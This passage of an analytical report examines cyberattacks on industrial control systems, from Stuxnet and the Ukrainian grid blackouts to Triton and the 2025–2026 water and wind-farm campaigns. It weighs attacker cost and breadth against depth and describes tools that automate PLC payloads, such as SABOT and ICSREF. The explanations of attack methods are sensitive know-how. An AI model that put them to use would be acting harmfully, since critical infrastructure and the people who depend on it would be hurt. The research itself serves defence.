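The physics was probably the easiest of these to learn. Langner notes that engineers had long known how fragile centrifuge rotors were, and the United States had experts who had already supplied Iran with faulty parts. Learning about the plant was much harder. Iran's engineers had apparently invented their method of releasing excess pressure themselves, so the attackers could not have learned it from the Pakistani design on which the centrifuges were based. Langner suggests that whoever provided the intelligence knew the plant in intimate detail. More generally, Slayton says that engineers pass on much of this knowledge in person and never write it down, so a hacker who copied every file at the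 plant would still not have it. The alternative is to use human spies, which is expensive and risky.

Testing was expensive too. Langner thinks Stuxnet's code was too complex to have worked untested. He concludes that its makers must have had a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because the same changes in pressure and speed affect empty centrifuges quite differently. The *New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had run such tests at its Dimona nuclear complex.

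The cost formula omits the last row of the table and counts the attacker's work on each plant only once. At Natanz, Iran changed the number and arrangement of centrifuges in each group. Langner says any such change would have made the pressure attack useless. The attackers therefore had to keep gathering knowledge, writing code and running tests for a plant they had already studied, as fast16's developers apparently had to for each new version of the simulation software. An attacker targeting 100 plants would have to keep up with changes at all of them.

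Some of the work belongs under shared development, because the Windows exploits, stolen certificates and techniques for taking over Siemens controllers would have helped against many other targets. But the exploits and certificates were useful only until somebody discovered them, and a worm on 100,000 computers is hard to keep secret.

### What Stuxnet cost, and who could afford it

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) compared what Stuxnet cost each side to test the common belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. According to her summary in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran probably spent tens of millions on defence. Both sides spent most of the money on skilled labour, which for the attackers included nuclear engineers who knew how to disrupt enrichment and people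 who could find flaws in Windows.

Slayton emphasises that these are rough estimates, and she did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such figures are. An attacker's false starts add to the cost, but outsiders rarely learn about them. De Volkskrant reported a higher figure, $1 billion, for developing Stuxnet. Costin Raiu, a former research director at the security company Kaspersky, gave a lower estimate of $20 million, according to a SecurityWeek article quoted in a reader's comment under Cluley's *Stuxnet*, a blog post about the $1 billion figure. The estimates may differ partly because they count different things, since writing the code costs far less than also spying on the plant and building a copy of part of it.

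Even if the attackers spent only $200 million and broke 2,000 centrifuges, the highest estimate, each one would have cost them $100,000. But they were trying to delay Iran's nuclear programme, which Slayton estimates both sides valued at around $10 billion a year. If a delay is worth a proportional share of that, three months would be worth $2.5 billion, several times what she thinks the attack cost. An attack can therefore cost much more than the defence against it and still be worthwhile for a government that cares enough about the target. Slayton warns against complacency for this reason.

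In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that the operation was so complex that it favoured a state with strong intelligence services, plenty of engineers and the patience to work on one target for years. Such a state was already powerful, and Stuxnet made it only slightly more so. Lindsay was disputing the view that the internet helps weak countries and groups against strong ones because attacks are becoming easier, defence is becoming harder, and anonymous attackers need not fear retaliation. He also thinks cyberattacks appeal most to governments that want to avoid open war, which may explain why the attackers went to such lengths to hide this one.

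The evidence on access, knowledge and testing supports Lindsay's argument about attacks like Stuxnet. A group of gifted hackers might have found the flaws in Windows, but it would not have had uranium centrifuges to practise on. Generalising from one operation is harder, though. Slayton notes that other scholars, including Lucas Kello, have used the same case to argue that attacking is easy, and the political scientist Brandon Valeriano objected to her choice of Stuxnet because it is probably an outlier. Lindsay has since moved away from treating it as a single event. The Hertie School's announcement of a talk by him describes Stuxnet as one of a series of secret campaigns over two decades. The discovery of fast16 fits that description.

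The United States may also have prepared a much wider attack on Iran. The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?* describes a plan called Nitro Zeus, which unnamed intelligence sources discussed in the documentary *Zero Days*. They said it was meant to bring the whole country to a halt if war broke out, and that it cost hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions. Their claims are hard to check, and the United States is not known to have carried out the plan. If the sources were right, even the country with the most experience of such attacks had to spend heavily to prepare one against many targets.

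Langner agrees that developing Stuxnet took a state's resources, "most of all for testing", but he doubts that later attackers would need them. He estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, and an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can save that money. Suppose that in the invented example of the bespoke attack, half of the payload and testing work at each plant went into disguise. Leaving out the disguise would reduce the work for each further plant from 1,000 days to 750, but 100 plants would still take more than 75,000 days.

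To save much more work, attackers would have to choose plants that resemble each other. Natanz was nearly unique, but Langner points out that power stations, substations and chemical plants use control systems from a handful of suppliers, often set up in similar ways. An engineer who knows one such plant well could use most of that knowledge at the next, and programmers could package the attack code into tools for people with less skill. Langner expected attackers to accept cruder and less reliable attacks in exchange for hitting many sites at once. For example, disabling several substations together could cause a wide blackout, while disabling one would hardly affect the grid. When he wrote this in 2013, he could not explain why nobody had tried it.

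## 2015–2022: Industroyer, Triton and the theory of the tradeoff

Langner had wondered why nobody had tried a crude attack on several substations at once. Two years later, on the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers carried one out against three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. They cut off more than 50 substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a blackout. The US government attributes it to Russia.

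Over the next two years, attackers attempted deeper attacks on a substation near Kyiv and a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, but achieved less. In 2021, Lennart Maschmeyer, then a researcher at ETH Zurich, proposed a general theory of why cyber operations tend to disappoint the governments that order them.

### Three distributors, switched off by hand

The attackers of 2015 had no malware that could operate a power grid. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a report by the US agency CISA based on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, describes how several people remotely took over the systems of three power companies and opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. The companies believed the attackers had logged in with stolen passwords. The three attacks took place within 30 minutes of each other.

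Investigators found malware called BlackEnergy at all three companies, and some early reports blamed it for the outage. E-ISAC, an information-sharing centre for the North American electricity industry, and SANS, a security training organisation, rejected this explanation in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). BlackEnergy helped the attackers get in, and another program erased computers afterwards, but neither could open a breaker. The attackers did that themselves, using the control software much as its makers intended.

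*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021) dates the start of the operation to emails with malicious attachments sent in May 2014, 19 months before the blackout. The attackers needed about five months to reach the industrial control systems and another 14 to learn to operate them. E-ISAC and SANS say only that the attackers could have studied the networks for six months or more, and consider this long reconnaissance their greatest strength, ahead of any of their tools.

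The attackers also tried to delay the repairs. They ruined devices that carried commands to the substations, arranged for backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded one company's call centre with calls. Technicians went to the substations and operated the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. But some of the devices were beyond repair, and two months later all three companies were still running their networks with restrictions.

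The attackers used a similar approach at each of the three companies, which presumably saved them some work. But they still had to break into each one, learn its control system, and have people ready to operate it on the day. To attack fifty companies, they would have needed many more trained people and more intrusions that nobody stopped before the chosen afternoon.

### Industroyer and the stage that failed

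A year later, shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, software did the switching at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and about a fifth of the city's residents lost power. The malware is known as Industroyer or CrashOverride. Staff at Ukrenergo, the national grid company, switched to manual control and restored power within 75 minutes.

Substation equipment exchanges commands and measurements in standard formats called protocols. Industroyer had modules for four of them, one of which could search for suitable devices by itself, according to *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021). With such modules, an attacker no longer needs a person to operate each site's control software. Utilities in many countries use the same protocols, so the modules could be useful elsewhere. *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), a report by the industrial security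 company Dragos, concludes that the developers built Industroyer as a framework for attacking other countries' grids too. The review *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) also takes the modular design as a sign that the developers meant to reuse it.

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, obtained copies of Industroyer and ran it in a simulated control room and substation. UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024) reports that the malware could attack old and modern equipment, from inside a substation or from a control centre hundreds of miles away. It relied on configuration files for information about the site, and its developers had not written it for one particular target.

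Industroyer therefore moved part of the payload work, *p* in the cost formula, into shared development. The attackers still had to get into Ukrenergo's network, find out which devices mattered there, and understand what would happen when the breakers opened. They also seem to have limited their testing. The Santa Cruz team found several places where the code did not follow the protocols correctly, so it worked with only some equipment. An attacker who took Industroyer to a hundred substations would have had to find and fix such errors, or accept that many of the attacks would fail.

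The substation lost about 203 megawatts, compared with a little over 130 in the 2015 attack, but for much less time. If the whole load had stayed off until the end of each outage, customers would have gone without roughly 780 megawatt-hours in 2015 and 250 in 2016. By this crude measure, the more advanced malware cut off about a third as much electricity as people with stolen passwords had. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), a conference paper on Industroyer, calls the malware's direct effects unimpressive considering what it could have done.

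Joe Slowik, an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the blackout was only a first step. Industroyer included a tool for disabling protective relays, devices that cut off a power line when the current becomes dangerous. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, Slowik reasoned that Ukrenergo's staff would try to restore the power quickly. If the relays were not working by then, a surge might damage the equipment, and repairs could have taken months.

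The relay tool, meant for the last stage of the attack, failed because of a coding mistake. According to Maschmeyer, it put the relays' network addresses in reverse order, so its commands never reached them. The attackers also reached fewer than the hundreds of control devices they had meant to disrupt. Slowik inferred the plan from the code and the order of events, and Dragos presents it as the most likely explanation, not a proven one. Slowik also thought that other safeguards in the grid might have prevented the damage even if the tool had worked.

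Some analysts have suggested that the attack was mostly a test, so the short outage was no great failure. Maschmeyer doubts this, because a government would be unlikely to spend years on a weapon and then reveal it for so little gain. Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, told him it would be "extraordinarily weird" to stage a whole attack as a proof of concept. Maschmeyer also pointed out that the group had not used these tools again. That argument is weaker now, because the group deployed a successor, Industroyer2, in 2022.

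Opening more breakers would not necessarily have made the attack deeper. The UC Santa Cruz team found that opening all of them at once can harm the wider grid less than opening a selection, because it disconnects power stations and consumers together and leaves the rest in balance. Alvaro Cardenas, who led the team, warns that a collapse of the whole grid could leave a country without power for several days. To cause one deliberately, an attacker would probably need to understand how the whole grid responds, as well as the substations under attack.

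### Triton

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which journalists have identified as Petro Rabigh. Their malware, Triton, reprogrammed the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. Disabling these controllers would remove one of the main protections against an accident, though it would not cause one by itself.

*MIT Technology Review* reported that the intruders had been in the company's office network since 2014. FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, found that they spent almost a year in the plant owner's networks before reaching the computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. They installed Triton so soon after reaching it that FireEye believed they had built and tested the malware beforehand. That would have required Triconex equipment and software that are not easy to obtain. The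 attackers also had to work out a protocol that Schneider had never published.

The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed changes. Like the float switch on the water tank, the key switch was a safeguard that no hacker could operate over a network. It would probably have stopped this attack if somebody had set it to block changes.

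A different safeguard exposed the intruders. Each controller has three processors that run the same program and compare results. Triton caused a mismatch between them, and the controllers shut down the plant, as designed. Staff mistook the cause of the first shutdown, in June 2017, for an equipment fault and restarted the plant. After another shutdown in August, investigators found the malware. Nobody was hurt, and the plant lost production but had no known damage.

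FireEye concluded, with moderate confidence, that the attackers wanted to be able to cause physical damage and had shut down the plant by accident. As far as is known, investigators recovered no code that would have pushed the plant's process into a dangerous state, so the attackers' final plan is even less certain than in the Industroyer attack.

Much of Triton could in principle work elsewhere. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that about 18,000 plants used Triconex controllers, though Triton was written for only some versions. An American indictment made public in 2022 alleges that the attackers, including an employee of a Russian government research institute, studied similar refineries in the United States in 2018 and tried to break into their owner's computers, but failed. They could already reprogram a common safety controller, but they still failed to gain access, the term *a*.

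### Comparing the three attacks

| | Ukraine, 2015 | Industroyer, 2016 | Triton, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 19 months from the first emails | 12 months more, or 31 from the same emails | About three years from the reported break-in |
| Targets | Three distributors, more than 50 substations | One transmission substation | Safety controllers at one plant |
| Intended effect | A blackout and a slow recovery | A blackout, then probably damaged equipment | Probably the ability to cause physical damage |
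| Achieved effect | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes | Two emergency shutdowns |

The attackers with the most modest aim affected the most sites and came closest to what they wanted. The two more ambitious operations each hit one site, took longer by most counts, and failed in the part meant to do lasting harm. In both, the attackers controlled the right equipment but made a small mistake in using it. An attacker gets few chances to correct such mistakes at a working plant, because the first failure may alert the staff.

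The three attacks resemble what Maschmeyer describes, but three are too few to establish a rule, and the same Russian group, Sandworm, carried out the two in Ukraine.

### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer classifies cyber operations as a form of subversion, which means secretly exploiting weaknesses in someone else's system to turn it against its owner. Spies do this with organisations, and hackers do it with computers. Subversion is attractive because it is cheaper and less risky than open war, but the attacker depends on a system that they did not design and that its owner can take back at any moment.

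He measures an operation by its speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of the work until the effect. Intensity combines the severity of the effect on each target (scope) with the number of targets (scale). Control covers both the attacker's hold on the target system and their ability to produce only the effects they want.

The trilemma is his claim that an attacker who improves one of these will usually lose some of the others. He argues that hidden attacks are slow because the attacker has to find a weakness in an unfamiliar system, use it without anyone noticing, extend their access until they can cause the effect, and keep that access until the right time. Attackers who hurry learn less about the system and make more mistakes, so they have less control and can do less harm. A stronger effect requires deeper access or more targets, which takes longer and gives defenders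 more chances to notice. More control requires more time to study the system, and attackers may have to leave out sensitive targets.

An attack is harder to keep secret when it has more targets. Suppose that each intrusion has a 95% chance of staying hidden until the day of the attack, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay hidden is then 86% with three targets, 36% with 20, and less than 1% with 100. This matters most if one victim's discovery warns the rest, which doesn't always happen. Maschmeyer reports that all the Ukrainian distributors had found signs of the intruders months before the 2015 blackout, and that none of them acted on them.

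He concludes that attackers can maximise at most two of the three variables. Stuxnet combined a severe effect with a high degree of control, but took about five years to develop. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he compares maximising all three to juggling three balls while running a competitive hundred metres, which is possible in theory but hardly anyone could do. The tradeoffs apply when other things are equal, so a more skilled group may do better on all three than a less skilled one.

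### Five operations in one conflict

To test the theory, Maschmeyer studied five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, using technical reports, leaked documents and interviews in Ukraine. The table gives his ratings.

| Operation | Time | Scale | Severity | Outcome |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Low | High | Staff restored the systems before the vote |
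| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | High | High | Power back within six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | High | Highest | Damaging stage failed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Highest | Medium | Spread far beyond Ukraine |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Low | Low | About 200 targets, little disruption |

The attack on the election commission was fast and had an important target, but the hackers overlooked the commission's backups. The grid attacks aimed for more severe effects and took much longer. BadRabbit shared much of its code with NotPetya, but its developers made the encryption reversible and required victims to install the program themselves. BadRabbit took twice as long to prepare as NotPetya and had far less effect. None of the five operations scored well on speed, intensity and control together. Maschmeyer says one that did would have counted against his theory.

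Only NotPetya measurably affected the balance of power, by reducing Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by about 0.5%. He argues that its enormous spread was a loss of control, because the attackers could not have predicted where it would go, and it brought American sanctions on Russia.

Maschmeyer chose this conflict because it should have favoured the attackers. Russia had skilled hackers with years to practise, spies inside Ukrainian institutions, and knowledge of the Russian technology in many Ukrainian plants. If the trilemma constrained them even there, he argues, it probably constrains others too. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how well the five cases fit the trilemma, and some of the ratings are open to question.

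The 31 months for the 2016 attack and the 19 months for the 2015 attack are both counted from the same emails. Counted from the first blackout, the 2016 attack took only 12 months, less time than the 2015 attack, although it aimed for a more severe effect. Neither figure is obviously right, because the attackers were building on what they had learned. Maschmeyer also rates the 2016 attack as the most severe because of what the malware could have done. It would rank lower by actual effect because, as Maschmeyer notes, it did less in practice than the 2015 attack.

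His reading of NotPetya depends on what the attackers wanted. If they did not care about foreign companies, they lost control over effects they had no wish to control, although Russia still suffered the sanctions. BadRabbit is a strange example of good control, since about 65% of its victims were in Russia. The study covers only five operations, four of which he attributes to Sandworm. He acknowledges that none of them tested his prediction that greater speed alone reduces both intensity and control, and he calls for studies of other attackers and many more cases.

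The evidence shows that these attackers repeatedly ran into the difficulties Maschmeyer describes. It gives much weaker support for a general law, or for any estimate of how much control an attacker loses by, for example, working twice as fast.

### Healey's objections and the reply

Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who had worked on cybersecurity at the White House, found the trilemma convincing as a description but disputed how much follows from it. He had described something close to the tradeoff between breadth and depth in 2013, when he wrote that the effects of cyberattacks had so far been "widespread but fleeting, or persistent but narrowly focused". Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, credits the trilemma with going beyond this description to make a prediction.

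He doubts, however, that the tradeoffs come from subversion, because a bomber commander in the Second World War also had to balance speed, the number of targets and control over what his crews hit. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that a bomb belongs to the attacker, and its explosive power does not depend on the target or on whether the victim knows it is coming. A hacker who is discovered, by contrast, may lose the ability to do anything. This seems right for most of the attacks described here. Ukrenergo, for example, could defeat Industroyer by switching to manual control.

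Healey would also add secrecy as a fourth variable, since some attackers hide carefully and others hardly bother. His example of carelessness is the Chinese group that broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange email servers. Maschmeyer sees secrecy as a condition that every operation must meet until it takes effect, and thinks the work of meeting it causes the other tradeoffs. He adds that the Exchange hackers started small and expanded only after a security company detected them. They were also spying, while his theory is about attacks that disrupt or damage something. The disagreement is partly about labels, but the example suggests that attackers can sometimes get wide access by giving up on secrecy.

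Healey's objection most relevant to breadth is that researchers pay too little attention to what he calls one-to-multitude attacks, in which a single operation reaches thousands of organisations. They overlook these attacks, he thinks, because they usually study one attacker and one victim at a time. He notes that the operations Maschmeyer found most successful, NotPetya and the attack on Viasat's modems, were of this kind. Maschmeyer accepts that hackers can cause effects on a vast scale but denies that scale makes these effects useful. He argues that the larger the scale, the harder it is to predict the results and the less clear it is what goal they serve. A government that shut down the internet would also hurt itself.

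This answer concerns an attack's value to the government behind it. A hospital or a power company has more reason to care about the damage, which can be severe even when the attacker gains nothing. Some attackers may also want chaos, or may not mind hitting bystanders. Poor control deters them less than it deters a government with a particular goal.

Healey also argues that many modest attacks could add up over time, and that governments may take greater risks in a major war than they did in the years Maschmeyer studied. Maschmeyer does not address cumulative effects in his reply, having told Healey he would cover them in a book. He answers the point about war by arguing that a government's willingness to take risks does not make an unfamiliar system easier to control.

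Maschmeyer and Healey both expected technology to matter. In the original article, Maschmeyer wrote that simpler and more standardised industrial systems could make it easier to cause physical effects at scale, and that AI might improve attackers' control over large operations. He expected AI to help defenders too. Healey objected that only a few rich organisations could afford such defences, leaving plenty of valuable targets. Maschmeyer replied that technology may change how much attackers give up for each gain but is unlikely to remove the tradeoffs. Neither offered much evidence on this point in 2022.

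### Are cyber operations slow by nature?

A more recent critic, Timothy Neslony, blames slowness on organisation. He is a retiring US Air Force officer who spent more than 20 years in cyber operations and policy. In *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is* (2026), an essay for the website *War on the Rocks*, he accepts that the trilemma describes how US Cyber Command has worked, but calls it a result of how the command was built, "not a law of physics".

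The command inherited its habits from the National Security Agency, whose spying operations could take months or years. Senior officials far from the situation must approve significant actions. Most of the roughly 6,200 people in its main force can use only tools that others have prepared, so work stops when a tool doesn't fit the target. Neslony says a few dozen people can write and adapt their own tools during an operation, and that only they consistently achieve speed, intensity and control together. He wants the command to turn their methods into software, including AI agents, that ordinary operators can use.

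If he is right about these few dozen people, the tradeoffs depend heavily on skill. But he gives no figures or case histories for their work, much of which is presumably secret. In his main example, a special forces team needed to find a hostage within 30 minutes. The hackers had to locate her, not damage anything, so their task was very different from an attack on a power station. He himself says that operations such as Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine's grid take months or years to develop.

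Some of his proposals would also shift work earlier rather than remove it. A team that already has access to a network and a suitable tool can act within minutes, but somebody had to gain the access and build the tool. Maschmeyer counts that time as part of the operation. It doesn't matter to a commander with an urgent problem, as long as the preparation is finished and still fits the target. Quicker approvals would actually save time, but nothing suggests that approvals delayed Sandworm or the makers of Triton, who needed the time to learn about equipment.

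### Where breadth and depth fit

Breadth corresponds to what Maschmeyer calls scale. Scale and the severity of the effect on each target together make up intensity, one of his three variables. An attack that slightly disrupts 100,000 computers and one that wrecks a single plant could therefore have similar intensity. The trilemma predicts that both would be hard to carry out quickly and with good control, and that an attack with great breadth and great depth would be harder still. It implies that more breadth must mean less depth only if the attacker's time and need for control are fixed, which limits the total intensity the attack can reach.

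Depth doesn't match any one of his variables either. Maschmeyer bases severity on a ranking of covert operations by how intrusive they are, so interference with an election scores high even without physical damage. His study treats how quickly the victim can undo the effect as a sign of control, whereas this report treats it as an important part of depth. The 2016 blackout therefore has the highest severity in his table, although its actual effect was one of the shallower ones.

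His idea of control is similar to *q* in the cost formula, the share of attempts that succeed, but it also accounts for harm to targets the attacker meant to spare, which the formula leaves out.

According to the cost formula, breadth and depth are hard to combine because plants differ, so the attacker has to repeat the work at each. Maschmeyer argues instead that more targets mean a greater risk of discovery and unexpected results, even if the targets are all alike. The Viasat attack of 2022 fits the cost formula, since the modems were alike and the attackers disabled tens of thousands at once. Maschmeyer could cite the German wind turbines that also lost their connections as evidence of poor control. But the attack still worked at about the time of the invasion, which was probably what mattered most to Russia.

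The formula has no direct equivalent of speed, because it counts days of work, while Maschmeyer counts calendar months. In the invented example, the bespoke attack takes 1,000 days of work for each further plant. An attacker with a separate team for each of 100 plants could work on all of them at the same time. By Maschmeyer's measure, this operation would be about as fast as an attack on a single plant, although it would take nearly 70 times as much work. No government is known to have had that many qualified teams. If AI could do the teams' work, an attacker could gain a great deal of breadth even if each attack took as long as before. AI could therefore make many deep attacks practical without breaking the trilemma.

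## 2012–2026: Reusable industrial attack tools and campaigns against many sites

Long before AI agents could study an industrial plant, people had found ways to attack one with less work. Academic researchers automated parts of the target-specific work, attackers built tools that worked at more than one site, and by 2026 several campaigns had reached dozens or hundreds of industrial sites at once. Most of these campaigns caused little physical harm, but a few caused a lot, including one that hit about 700 sites in one night.

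### Software that reads control programs

After the discovery of Stuxnet, most people assumed that malware could not attack PLCs automatically unless its makers already knew the physical process. In *On Dynamic Malware Payloads Aimed at Programmable Logic Controllers* (2011), Stephen McLaughlin described this assumption and began to look for ways around the need for such knowledge.

One obstacle was working out which of a PLC's memory addresses controls which pump or valve. Often the only way was to read the labels on the wires. McLaughlin and McDaniel (2012), in *SABOT*, automated this step. The attacker first describes how the plant behaves, for example that the valve for ingredient A opens when somebody presses the start button. SABOT copies the control program from the PLC, turns it into a logical model, and searches for addresses that behave as the description says the devices should.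 In symbols, it looks for a mapping μ such that:

**M ⊨ μ(φ)**

Here *M* is the model of the control program and *φ* is the attacker's description. *μ(φ)* is the same description with an address in place of each device's name, and ⊨ means that the description is true of the model. Suppose that in the program, switching on input x4 always switches on output y1. Then x4 may be the start button and y1 the valve. Other pairs of addresses may also fit that statement, but each further statement rules some of them out. Once SABOT has a mapping that fits every statement, it can fill the addresses into an attack written in terms of named devices.

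McLaughlin and McDaniel tested SABOT on control programs for five processes: filling containers, running a motor, operating traffic lights, neutralising acid and switching railway tracks. They also made versions with features that the attacker's description left out, such as an emergency stop button or a second copy of the process. SABOT at first identified every device in all versions of three processes, and after some refinements it did so for four. It still made mistakes in the acid process because a valve and an indicator light could switch on and off under the same conditions. No analysis took more than two minutes.

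SABOT reduced the work of building a payload, but the attacker still had to supply most of the knowledge of how the plant behaves. McLaughlin and McDaniel write that SABOT is not for attackers who lack this knowledge. It also handled only on/off signals and timers, whereas many dangerous states depend on a quantity such as pressure.

The ICSREF software (Keliris and Maniatakos, 2018) does not need a description from the attacker. It analyses a compiled control program, which contains machine instructions without the engineers' names and comments. It works out how the parts of the program fit together, finds where the program reads sensors or commands equipment, and recognises standard functions. One of these is the PID controller, a widely used formula for holding a quantity such as temperature at a chosen value. ICSREF can recover the settings that engineers gave the controller.

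The researchers ran ICSREF on 1,704 simple programs of their own and on 266 programs from public code repositories, which came from several industries. It correctly reconstructed the structure of every program they checked, but they checked only one program by each outside author in detail. Analyzing a program of average size took about a minute.

They then put ICSREF on a smartphone and connected it to a PLC. The phone analysed the PLC's program, generated an altered version and installed it, without prior information about the process. The PLC ran two of the 18 control loops in a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use for such experiments. In a real plant, somebody would have to carry the phone in and connect it.

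An attacker can learn from a loop's settings what value the controller tries to hold and how strongly it reacts to a change, but not how much pressure a vessel can take or where the plant has a mechanical check valve. Green and colleagues had found such gaps on their two-tank rig. An attacker using ICSREF could therefore disturb a process without knowing how much harm to expect, and one simulated plant is little evidence of how often such attacks would work.

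ICSREF also handled programs for only one software platform, CODESYS, which many makers of PLCs use. Somebody has to work out by hand how each platform builds its programs. Keliris and Maniatakos say this work is needed only once per platform, so it counts as shared development in the cost formula. But even if such tools removed all the payload work in the invented example of the bespoke attack, attacking 100 plants would take 70,500 days instead of 100,500, because the attacker would still have to get into each plant, learn what would harm it and test the attack.

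### PIPEDREAM, Industroyer2 and FrostyGoop

In April 2022, American agencies warned of a toolkit that Dragos named PIPEDREAM. It could find and manipulate PLCs from Schneider Electric and Omron, as well as servers that use a common standard for exchanging industrial data. Part of it worked through CODESYS, so its developers might have adapted it to hundreds of other devices. Dragos thought a state was behind it and that its likely first targets were electricity and liquefied natural gas sites, but the American warning did not name a country. No one is known to have disrupted a plant with the toolkit before investigators found it.

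PIPEDREAM provided reusable code for communicating with many kinds of controller, so its operators would not have had to write that code for each attack. They would still have needed to know what to tell each controller to do. Nobody is known to have used PIPEDREAM for sabotage, so its real success rate is unknown.

Industroyer2 became public in the same month and was much narrower. On 8 April 2022, the Russian group Sandworm tried to use it to cut power from a Ukrainian energy company's substations. Unlike the original Industroyer, it supported only one protocol, and its developers had written the details of the target's equipment into the program. ESET, a Slovak security company that analysed the malware, pointed out that the attackers would have to rebuild it for every new victim.

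Ukrainian defenders stopped the attack, which officials said could have left about two million people without electricity. The group already had a framework for attacking many grids, but that framework had not led to many attacks, and this time the group went back to a tool for one target. It may have wanted something with fewer parts that could fail, since the framework had contained several errors, or it may have had little time during the invasion.

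In January 2024, attackers used FrostyGoop to disrupt a district heating company in the Ukrainian city of Lviv, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos found that the malware could read and change values on devices that use Modbus, a simple and very common industrial protocol. The attackers' commands led to wrong measurements, and the heating system malfunctioned. The attackers had probably entered the company's network about nine months earlier, through a router exposed to the internet. Dragos did not attribute the attack to a known group.

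The malware could in principle be used against a great many devices, but the attackers are known to have used it against only one company. The attack left many buildings cold because they all depended on that company for heat.

### From a message on a screen to a flooded utility

Attackers can also reach many sites by searching for one product that many owners have left exposed. In November 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers took over small controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. Many were on the open internet and had a default password or none. The group compromised at least 75 controllers in the United States, many of them in the water sector, according to Clubic's *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C* (2026).

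In most cases the attackers replaced the display with a message against Israel. The water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, switched a pumping station to manual operation and kept the water flowing. But in the west of Ireland, an attack on a small local scheme left roughly 180 homes without water for two days. American agencies blamed a part of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and later imposed sanctions on several of its officials.

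Attacks on exposed controllers became more intrusive in 2026. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that American agencies had, since at least March, been tracking a group they believed had ties to Iran. The group targeted controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. The attackers connected with the manufacturers' own configuration software and needed no exploit. They copied the files containing the control programs and falsified the data on operators' screens. By 22 July, investigators had also seen them disable shutdown and alarm logic, according to the security news site The Hacker News. This resembles what the makers of Triton attempted, though here the protection ran on ordinary controllers. It is unclear how many sites the group reached.

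On 26 and 27 July, somebody attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Braham's water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, which staff then ran by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost some automatic controls but kept their services running, though Maple Plain declared a local emergency. On 28 July, the state's IT agency knew of no active requests for residents to change how they used drinking water.

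The agency told The Hacker News that the incidents had similar timing, targets and methods of access, but it did not disclose the methods. It was still finding out how many of the roughly 30 systems had their operations disrupted, so the attack's breadth could be much smaller than that number suggests. Researchers at the security company Tenable suspect CyberAv3ngers because of the pattern of targets, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities*. State officials had not attributed the attack by the end of July.

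The FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency then reported that incidents since 27 July had affected utilities in at least seven states. All the incidents involved exposed controllers from one product family. The attackers changed network addresses and passwords, so staff could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. The two agencies did not name an attacker or connect these incidents to Minnesota.

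An attacker can lock staff out of a controller without knowing what it does. At one utility, the pumps may keep running safely on their last settings, while at another, a tank may overflow because nobody can stop the pump. The attacker can repeat the same action at every site but has little control over the result.

Exposed devices are easy to find. According to a count by the security company Cato Networks, cited by Help Net Security, requests that tried to read data from industrial devices went to 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries between September and November 2025. All the attempts to change data came from a single machine.

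### Poland's wind farms and heating plants

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, describes all the attacks as purely destructive and comparable to arson.

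The attackers entered the wind and solar farms through remote-access devices that accepted logins from the internet without a second check, such as a code from a phone. CERT Polska also notes that companies in this industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. Once inside, the attackers logged in, mostly with default passwords, to the controllers that linked each farm to the local grid operator and ruined the controllers' software. SecurityWeek reports that some industrial devices suffered permanent damage.

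At least some of the destruction was automated, and it worked because the farms had similar equipment and similar passwords. Where the operator's computer had a different password, the attackers could not get in and the computer survived. If an attempt on one device in a section of the network failed, the attack did not continue to the next device.

The attack had considerable breadth and did lasting damage to control equipment. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and solar panels kept producing electricity, much as Enercon's turbines had after the Viasat attack. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access that they might have interrupted production too. Even if all 30 farms had stopped, the national grid would have remained stable.

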